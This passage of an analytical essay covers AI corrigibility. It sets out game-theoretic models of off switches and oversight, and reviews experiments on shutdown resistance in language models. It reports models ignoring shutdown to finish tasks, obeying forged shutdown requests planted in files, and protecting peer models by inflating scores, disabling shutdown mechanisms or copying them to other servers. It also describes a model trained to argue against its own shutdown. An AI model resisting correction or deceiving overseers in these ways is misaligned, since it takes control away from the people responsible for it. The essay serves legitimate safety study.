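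Russell and Hadfield-Menell also disagree about how much a small error in the machine's objective matters. Russell says that if the machine's final objective still gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably be far better off than without the machine. That is hard to dispute, but Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete objectives means that an objective that is nearly right as written may give people much less than 99.9%.

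Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. That seems right, and it limits what each side has shown. Fully updated deference isn't a separate flaw if the machine learns well and its initial beliefs allow for the truth. If those beliefs leave out the truth, the machine has the same problem as Carey's faulty robot.

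Developers could reduce the danger by letting a machine learn, and inspecting what it has learned, before they give it any power to act. This would catch some errors early, but not those the inspectors failed to recognise, and the machine might still have no reason to accept correction later.

### When the switch ends more than one decision

Switching a machine off for good also prevents everything useful it might have done later. Suppose the travel machine plans the woman's weekend every week for 100 weeks. It can propose coach tours or walking trips, and for each kind it initially assigns a 50% probability to a trip being worth +1 to her and 50% to its being worth −1. Her only options are to allow a proposal or switch the machine off permanently.

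The machine proposes a coach tour, and she presses the switch. If it obeys, both get 0 from then on. If it stays on, does nothing that week and proposes a walking trip the next, it has a 50% chance of 99 good weekends, worth 49.5 on average. The machine therefore ignores the switch, even though it shares her payoffs and she never makes mistakes.

Part of the problem is that she could not reject the tour without shutting the machine down. If she could also answer "not this one", she would order a shutdown only when walking trips were bad for her too. The machine would then gain nothing by staying on.

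This solution can fail if she makes mistakes. Suppose that when she dislikes coach tours but likes walking, she orders a shutdown by accident 10% of the time. After a shutdown order, the machine assigns a 1 in 11 chance that she likes walking. If it expects her to answer correctly the next time, staying on is worth 99/11 = 9. With only one week left, staying on would be worth about 0.09. When a machine expects to do more work, a smaller chance that the order was a mistake is enough for it to gain by ignoring the order.

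What the machine does after ignoring the order also matters. Here it drops the coach tour and asks about something else, which is much less dangerous than booking the tour anyway. Researchers could reasonably call the machine partly corrigible, but this behaviour would not reliably protect an operator who had found a fault that the machine could not represent.

### The cost of asking

The woman could avoid some mistakes by approving each step of a long plan separately, since short steps are easier to judge. But she would have to answer many more questions, as she would with Nayebi's machine, which asks permission even for trivial actions.

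When the travel machine was 99% sure that a trip suited her, Δ was only 0.08, so if a question costs her 0.1, the machine books without asking. If its confidence is justified, 1,000 such trips should include about 10 bad bookings, which cost her 80 in total. Asking every time would cost her 100, so she is better off if it doesn't ask.

The machine would ask more often if answering took her less time. She could, for example, approve several similar trips at once or give the machine a general rule. Both save time, but they make her less likely to notice a trip that differs from the rest.

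### Choosing when to oversee

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat attention as something both sides must decide how to use. At each step, an already trained AI system proposes an action. A control layer, the machine player, chooses whether to "play", meaning the action goes ahead, or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the machine asks and she oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. These rules describe work that happens too quickly or too often for people to step in uninvited, so her control depends on whether the machine asks.

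The main result is for Markov potential games. In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. In a Markov potential game, players make decisions over many steps, and the same condition holds for each player's total discounted payoff. Every game with a shared payoff qualifies, with that payoff as the potential, and so do some games in which the players' payoffs differ.

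Suppose the machine switches from asking to playing in one situation and does at least as well as before, while the human keeps the same strategy. The potential then can't have fallen. The human's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on the machine's strategy. If that term doesn't fall either, the machine's added autonomy can't leave her worse off.

Overman and Bayati call the condition on the last term the ask-burden assumption. It means that the woman gets no separate benefit from being asked. This can fail in ordinary life. If playing raises the potential by 1 but she values making her own decisions at 2, the machine gains 1 by not asking and she loses 1.

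The requirement for a potential is even more restrictive. Consider the travel machine with a private stake k in each booking, and let "oversee" mean that she stops bad trips. The players can go round all four combinations of choices, changing one choice at a time:

1. From play and trust, the machine switches to asking. Its payoff doesn't change, because she lets everything through.
2. She switches to overseeing and gains 3.2.
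3. The machine switches back to playing, and its payoff changes by 0.4k − 3.2.
4. She switches back to trusting, and her payoff doesn't change.

They are back where they started, so in a potential game these changes must add up to 0. They add up to 0.4k, so no potential exists unless k is 0. With a stake of 12, the machine gains 1.6 by booking at once while she loses 3.2. The theorem therefore does not cover the conflict that made bargaining necessary in this example.

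Overman and Bayati present these conditions as specifications that designers should build into the control layer, without claiming that they arise naturally. This is more realistic than finding a potential function for a system whose payoffs nobody knows. They also prove a weaker result for imperfect designs. If each player's private rewards add or subtract at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the machine can reduce the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, even a κ of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 4.

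### What the Oversight Game's experiments found

For their experiments, the two researchers gave both players the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of strategies exists, some safe pair uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce its penalty by changing strategy alone without making the pair unsafe.

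But the game can also have a bad equilibrium. One example is a step where the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, with the main costs from the paper's first experiment, which are 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. Both players get the payoffs below.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

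It is an equilibrium for the machine to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the machine to play and the human to trust. If she never oversees, the machine loses 0.1 by asking, and if it never asks, she loses 0.1 by overseeing. The machine does better to ask as long as she oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so learners are unlikely to get stuck in the second equilibrium. If the penalty were 1 instead of 50, she would have to oversee more than 10% of the time, and an inattentive overseer could teach the machine that asking is pointless.

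In the first experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find an efficient route through a simulated grid, then put lava across that route in three places. The simulated overseer could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so she replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After training, the agent and overseer reached the goal without entering the lava. Both intervened on 28.2% of steps, down from about 50% at the start. An overseer who is worse at the task than the machine can therefore still be useful, at least if she can tell which moves are safe.

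In the second experiment, language models handled tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One model chose whether to play or ask, and another took the human's role. Averaged over ten training runs, the first model asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the second oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate oversight without talking to each other, but much weaker evidence about how people would behave. The researchers had labelled the steps as risky or safe, and overseeing a risky step when the machine asked always prevented harm. The experiment also didn't include anyone like a tired employee, who may approve a request without reading it when she sees it for the hundredth time.

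Performance on the task can also suffer. Overman and Bayati limit this loss in a third theorem, but only if each correction is nearly as good for the task as the original action. Shutting down will often fail this condition when the machine has useful work left to do.

### Two machines and one human

Adding another machine can remove the incentive to defer even when all the payoffs are shared. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different machine. Each machine can launch its campaign, scrap it or wait for the marketing manager's decision. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the firm gets 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have.

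Both machines aim for the firm to do well, but each believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but is noisily rational, with β = 1. The table lists what each machine expects the firm to earn, with machine 1's estimate first.

| | Machine 2 launches | Machine 2 waits | Machine 2 scraps |
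|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Machine 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Machine 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each machine prefers to wait if the other scraps its campaign, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. A developer who tested either machine alone would find that it defers.

If both machines wait, Machine 1's expected payoff is 0.39. It could get 0.41 by launching, so it launches. Machine 2's expected payoff is then 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Machine 1 still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). Both launching is therefore the only pure-strategy equilibrium, although each machine would have a higher expected payoff if both waited.

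Machine 1 launches its campaign because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which Machine 1 expects to lose money. If the manager never made mistakes, she would choose the best outcome still available, so waiting would be at least as good as launching whatever the other machine did.

The example also assumes that each machine knows the other disagrees but keeps its own estimate. That is odd for two machines with the same goal, because each machine's estimate is evidence for the other. If they shared what they knew and both came to value each campaign at 0 on average, neither would want to launch when the other did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Sharing information may therefore help, if the machines can trust each other's reports.

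### When deference carries over to a group

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when payoffs are additive, meaning that the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, any number of machines that would each defer individually will also defer as a group.

The proof uses the formula for a noisily rational human. If both machines wait, the human chooses among four outcomes, worth 0, u₁, u₂ and u₁ + u₂. She picks each with probability proportional to e^(value/β). The weight for the last outcome, e^((u₁+u₂)/β), equals e^(u₁/β) × e^(u₂/β), so her choice is equivalent to two independent decisions. Whatever machine 2 does adds the same amount to the value of each of machine 1's options, so machine 1 faces the same decision as it would alone.

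For other combinations, each machine's decision depends on its action's marginal contribution, or how much the action adds when the other machine also acts. If machine 2 launches, launching the first campaign changes the firm's result from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Machine 1 waits only if, as the only machine, it would wait before taking an action worth that difference.

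Machine 1's estimate of the difference has an average of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Under the bell-curve rule, it defers only if the average is no more than half the variance, which is 0.16, so it launches. When it considered its own campaign alone, the average was higher, at 0.48, but the variance was 1 and the limit was 0.5, so it deferred. The second machine's launch leaves less at stake in the manager's decision, so her advice is worth less compared with the risk that she will get it wrong.

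Small departures from additivity can be enough to stop a machine from waiting. Suppose a machine values its action at 0.4 on average, again with a variance of 1 and β = 1, so it would wait if alone. If two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15, the average rises to 0.55, which is above the limit, and the machine acts whenever it expects the other machine to act. Agrawal and colleagues report such failures under several other ways of combining payoffs and regard them as the norm. These results don't establish how often the failures would occur between real machines, which depends on the machines' beliefs as well as their payoffs.

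### Expecting the other machine to act

Some games have two stable outcomes, one where both sides wait and one where both act. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for human decisions, diplomacy gives each a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2.

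Each system does best to wait if the other waits and to act if the other acts. Leaving aside the option to switch off, a system should wait if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 3 chance that the other will wait. A visible commitment to wait for people could therefore keep both systems under control, and a false report that one system had acted could make the other act too.

In the advertising example, one machine's commitment wouldn't be enough, because machine 1 would still gain by launching even if machine 2 kept a promise to wait. The firm would need a rule that bound both machines, or separate campaign budgets that kept one machine's launch from changing the value of the other's. Separate budgets would make the payoffs closer to additive, which is one of the solutions that Agrawal and colleagues suggest.

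### When a more reliable human receives fewer questions

A single machine has more reason to ask a human to choose its action when the human is more reliable. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found that with two machines, a more reliable human can give them less reason to ask. In their model, each machine either chooses between two actions or asks a human to choose. The human picks the better action with some probability and otherwise picks the worse one.

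When each machine's best action didn't depend on what the other did, the machines asked the human more if she was more reliable, as expected. The researchers then made the machines unsure whether they were in a game of that kind or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends entirely on what the other player does. For some combinations of beliefs, a machine became more likely to ask as the human became less reliable.

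Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't fully explain it. A likely explanation is that when players randomise in equilibrium, their probabilities keep the other player indifferent between options. In the zero-sum checkpoint game, suppose the machine's payoff for slipping past A rose from 1 to 3, while the inspector's payoffs stayed the same. The machine would still take A half the time, but the inspector would guard A two-thirds of the time instead of half. Making one option better for a player can change the opponent's behaviour without changing the player's own. Better human advice could have similarly indirect effects.

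They also study a machine that defends a computer network against an attacker. Interruption matters here because the defender might disrupt essential systems to remove an intruder. The result for a single machine largely carries over. The defender has a reason to ask the human if it is unsure about the relevant payoffs and she always advises it correctly, but it gains nothing by asking if she chooses at random.

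This depends on favourable assumptions. The human sees the attacker's move before she advises the defender, and the attacker doesn't know she is involved. A real attacker who knew the defender paused to ask for advice might strike during the pause. The researchers also expect defenders to ask less when there are more attackers and more possible actions, because advice from an error-prone human is then less informative.

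### Testing deference in deployment

All of these models fix what the machines know and how they choose, but deployed systems may keep learning. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether machines that start out asking for supervision could "learn their way" out of it. Developers could check for this by recording how often a machine asks over several months. A good assistant should also need to ask less over time, so developers would have to show the user a random sample of the decisions the machine made without asking. If she objected more often than the machine had predicted, it would have stopped asking too early.

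A second test would change something the machine believes it has already learned. For instance, the woman's employer could secretly arrange for her to start refusing a trip she had always accepted. A machine that treated one refusal as a slip might be reasonable, but one that overruled ten in a row would have the fault Yudkowsky describes. Developers could also compare how often a machine obeys shutdown orders when it has one task left and when it has a hundred. If it obeyed less often with more work ahead, single-task tests would have overestimated its deference.

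The Oversight Game needs a trial with real overseers who work full shifts. Researchers could insert known hazards into routine requests and measure how many the overseers catch, and whether the machine asks less often after they have approved several requests without checking them. If the machine does ask less often, an organisation using it would need to check its overseers' attention as carefully as it checks the machine.

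The most informative test for several machines is to compare how each behaves alone with how they all behave together on the same tasks. Developers could also tell one machine that another was about to act and see whether it still waited. If machines pass these tests only when their tasks are independent, an organisation could keep the tasks separate or require one human decision before any machine can act. Such a rule would slow the group, which may be acceptable for advertising campaigns but much harder to accept during a cyberattack.

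## How present AI systems behave when they are about to be stopped

Nobody wrote down the payoffs of today's language models, so researchers must infer from a model's behaviour which kind of game it is playing. One useful experiment is to tell the model plainly that people want shutdown to take priority over its task, because each position predicts a different response.

An AI system that shares the human's payoffs should stop, because the instruction is evidence that stopping is better for her than carrying on, and the system has no separate interest in carrying on. It should continue only if its evidence suggests that she is mistaken or that someone else sent the message. A system with opposed payoffs should keep resisting, since the instruction shows that she wants it to stop. A system with a private stake should stop only if that stake is smaller than the harm that carrying on would do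 her. A system with built-in acceptance should stop whatever the stakes, and shouldn't need the instruction.

An opposed model might also stop because it suspects a test, so good behaviour in an experiment can't completely rule out opposed payoffs.

### Shutdown before the task is done

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested thirteen models for their 2026 paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, which Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of its kind. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

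OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer version, which said to comply even if this interfered with the task, left Grok 4's resistance at 67%. That rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

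GPT-5 and o3 behaved roughly as the shared-payoff model predicts. Grok 4 is harder to classify, but a machine whose payoffs were opposed to the user's would have had no reason to comply when the wording got stronger. Grok 4's pattern could come from a private stake in finishing the task, if the stronger wording persuaded it that stopping mattered more to the user, or from a poor understanding of which instruction took priority.

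TRT World reports that models in Palisade's updated tests resisted more often when a message told them they would never run again. This looks like a preference for survival, but a permanent shutdown is also worse for the task than a temporary one, because a model that might run again could finish the problems later.

### Whether the models misunderstood

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions could explain the resistance to shutdown. They told three leading models that shutdown took priority and explained that complying meant requesting the next problem as usual. Thorstad reports that the resistance then disappeared. It was also absent when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

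In another version, the DeepMind team asked for shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, and every model complied. In the original version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, since the threat of deletion should have triggered one. But the reply doesn't account for Grok 4, the model that resisted most, because it wasn't tested.

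It also challenges Omohundro less than it may seem to. Like his chess robot, a language model can resist shutdown to finish its task, without any survival drive. The important difference is that a user could change these models' priorities with a few sentences, whereas the robot's objective is fixed.

Thorstad adds that the study covered a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems generous to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in most runs unless told not to.

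### Stop requests during programming work

To test more tasks, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley, turned recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They cut a recording off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and gave the result to a model. The model could stop, ask for a check of the request's digital signature to see whether the trusted operator had sent it, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or carry on with the task. The last three counted as non-compliance.

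The team took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding agents). Combining these with seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests.

Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The team also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. A model failed if it obeyed a fake request.

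| Model | SWE-chat, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
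| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

The last two columns show why a low rate of non-compliance can mislead. Without a check, the models that stopped most reliably for real requests also tended to stop for fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro may stop whenever it reads something that looks like an order. A machine that shares the human's payoffs ought to ignore a forged request, because the request gives it no information about what the human wants.

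Most models complied more often when the check was available, which suggests that doubts about who sent the request had caused some of the noncompliance. However, the version with the check also included instructions on how to stop and a reminder that models could verify the request, so clearer instructions may have caused some of the improvement, as in the DeepMind experiment.

Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all of the non-compliance either. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant replies, but it had used the check in few of those cases. A machine whose goal was to do what the operator wanted would have used it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the request, although these were less than 1% of all SWE-chat replies. Some of these failures may be mistakes, since in 18.5% of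 the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat the model accepted the shutdown but chose the option to postpone it.

### What made the models carry on

How often models complied with a shutdown request depended on the reason given. They complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. If finishing has no value to anyone, neither a machine with shared payoffs nor one with a private stake in completing useful work has a reason to continue. A machine that accepted every shutdown request would have complied equally with all six requests.

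Non-compliance on SWE-bench was highest when the model was warned that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). In one case, Kimi K3 was told to stop but treated the budget as a deadline, replying, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The timing of non-compliance also helps to distinguish a tendency to finish work from a preference for running longer. Omohundro's chess robot loses more from a shutdown when it has more games left to play, so a model that reasoned like it would resist most near the start. On SWE-bench, non-compliance instead rose from 0.3% in the earliest tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the latest, and more of the late replies claimed that the work was nearly finished. This looks more like a tendency to finish work. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because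 Qwen called fewer of the late requests suspicious.

### Models that protect other models

An organisation may also have one AI system supervise another and shut it down if necessary. The shutdown wouldn't stop the supervising system itself, and might not interrupt any task it has.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied how AI models behave when another model faces shutdown. Kahn (2026) describes the experiments in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model at a fictional company had to evaluate another model or manage the files that contained it. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nothing in the prompt told the supervising model to prevent this.

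All seven models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown mechanism or copying it to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model to another server in up to 97% of trials. Some models inflated the scores only when they didn't expect people to be watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical.

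The presence of another model also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another model, and in 1% when it didn't.

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, led by Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart, tested groups of agents (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord*, 2026). The main result was that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% in control runs (etailment, *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche*, 2026). The Stuttgarter Zeitung headline instead refers to agents sabotaging their own shutdown.

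The researchers had asked the agents only to look around their environment, so that no unfinished task could explain the result. The agents interfered more often when there were more of them and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less often when the other agent was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

That last result is the closest this study comes to the experiment with a plain instruction, and it is evidence against purely shared payoffs. It fits better with the agents having a private stake in another system's survival, one that is larger when the loss is permanent. But the interference nearly disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, and fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. If these models have such a stake, it seems to influence them little once they have ordinary work to do.

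### Which explanation fits best

Developers reward models during training for completing tasks, so a model may learn to keep going when it should stop. This explanation fits the maths experiment and many of the replies in ShutdownMod. In 12% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat, the model's main stated reason was that the task comes first. These figures are weak evidence of causes, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant SWE-bench replies gave no reason. An unfinished task also can't explain why agents protected a partner when they had nothing to finish.

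The possibility that models misread their instructions explains well why clearer wording changes how they respond to being shut down, but it doesn't explain well why a model would confirm a request and then postpone its shutdown to submit its work.

Role-play plausibly explains why some models protected others. A fictional company, a trusted colleague and a threat of deletion resemble the start of a story, and models learn from many stories. Hagendorff's team similarly thinks the systems reproduce behaviour and arguments from their training data, including one agent's comparison of shutdown to murder, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers as also considering "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as a possible explanation. Song told Kahn that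 her team doesn't know the cause.

Role-play would make the results less informative about a model's lasting preferences, but they could be just as worrying, because an agent with access to a company's servers can do the same damage whether it is protecting a colleague or playing a character who does.

A model could also learn a preference for continuing to run. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on example answers in which its continued operation was worth preserving. In later conversations, the model argued against being shut down or replaced, citing unfinished work and the context it had built up. In one conversation, it was a university help desk's assistant during an account migration. A judging model scored that conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, because the assistant clearly argued to keep running but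 didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

This shows that training can produce such advocacy, but not that developers' usual training does. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But those models were answering questionnaires, and what a model says about shutdown may differ from what it does.

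No single explanation covers all the experiments. Task completion and unclear instructions probably account for most of the resistance when the model itself is about to be stopped, while role-play or a learned aversion to harm better explains why models protect others.

### What artificial set-ups can show

This kind of experiment can show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions change it, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, especially if researchers looked for a situation that would produce it. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that models in earlier experiments had schemed to preserve themselves largely because the prompts stressed the importance of their goal. Without that language, which companies almost never use in real prompts, the risk fell almost to nothing. Song says her team's prompts didn't contain such language.

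Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore somewhat more convincing than those on the other collections, although the tested models may notice different clues from the judges.

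ShutdownMod has other limits. The researchers blocked the commands that models proposed, and a model that chose to stop only produced a reply saying so. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would have scored as fully compliant. All the tasks involved software, and the only goals were those the model received in the conversation.

Even a low rate of failure to stop can matter when people use a system very often. At 0.3%, a million requests to stop would produce about 3,000 failures. Most would probably do no harm in routine programming, but an operator stopping an agent in an emergency would need a much lower rate.

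### An assistant trained in an assistance game

Developers don't normally train language models to play assistance games, so the models above aren't a direct test of that proposal. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, did train such an assistant for *AssistanceZero* in 2025, but it builds houses in the video game Minecraft.

Only the human player can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

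A standard trial-and-error method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early moves were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the human's building plan and next moves, then uses these predictions to search ahead for good actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and saved about four moves. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

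The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is a small version of what Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proposed. But the game has no off switch, and each house has one correct plan. The result is good evidence that researchers can solve large assistance games, but not much evidence about whether a more capable assistant would accept shutdown.

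In ordinary preference training, raters compare conversations that differ only in the last message. This favours replies that look good immediately over questions that would help later, and raters may reward a reply whose faults they miss. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a whole conversation as an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated person unless it also fooled the judge.

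The team left this for future work. If the simulated person never wanted to stop, even a successful version would teach the assistant little about shutdown, so developers would need to simulate people who change their minds or cancel the task.

### Developers' written rules

Developers can also try to make a model accept interruption by writing rules and training the model to follow them. Anthropic uses an 80-page constitution for its Claude models. Kahn reports that it tells Claude to be "broadly safe" and not to help anyone harm others, where "others" seems to mean people. It doesn't tell Claude to preserve itself or other AI systems.

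The constitution also says that Anthropic will try to store the parameters of withdrawn models and look for ways to do so even if the company closes. This promise could weaken a model's reason to resist shutdown, but Kahn points out that it might also give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important, which could give it more reason to resist.

Only tests can show whether training has made a system behave as its developer intended in the written rules, or whether Thornley's training method makes machines neutral about when they shut down.

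### Putting a language model in the off-switch game

No published experiment seems to have tested a language model in the off-switch game. The closest is *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering*, in which a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The study examines whether adjusting the model's internal activity can make it choose "stop" more often without changing its answers to unrelated questions. It explicitly doesn't treat a "keep" answer as evidence of a motive.

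A closer test would give a model the three choices that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, and vary the machine's uncertainty and the human's reliability, since their result depends on both. In the travel example, the model could know only the usual odds that the trip suits the woman, and she could make the wrong decision on 10% of trips in one version and 45% in the other.

| The model's preferences | She is wrong 10% of the time | She is wrong 45% of the time |
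|---|---|---|
| Shared payoffs | Waits | Books at once |
| Opposed payoffs | Switches itself off | Switches itself off |
| Shared payoffs plus a private stake of 12 | Books at once | Books at once |
| Built-in acceptance | Waits | Waits |

Each position predicts a different pattern of behavior, but a simple request to stop can't reveal the difference. A model that shares the human's payoffs and one with built-in acceptance of interruption both stop when the order is clear and sensible, so the experiments so far can't distinguish them. They behave differently only when the human is likely to be wrong.

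If the prompt told the model which payoff to maximise, the test would measure its arithmetic. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the off-switch game, in which case it could repeat the expected answer. A better test would hide the same odds in ordinary work, such as a long series of bookings or refunds, and record when the model asked for approval as its user became less reliable.
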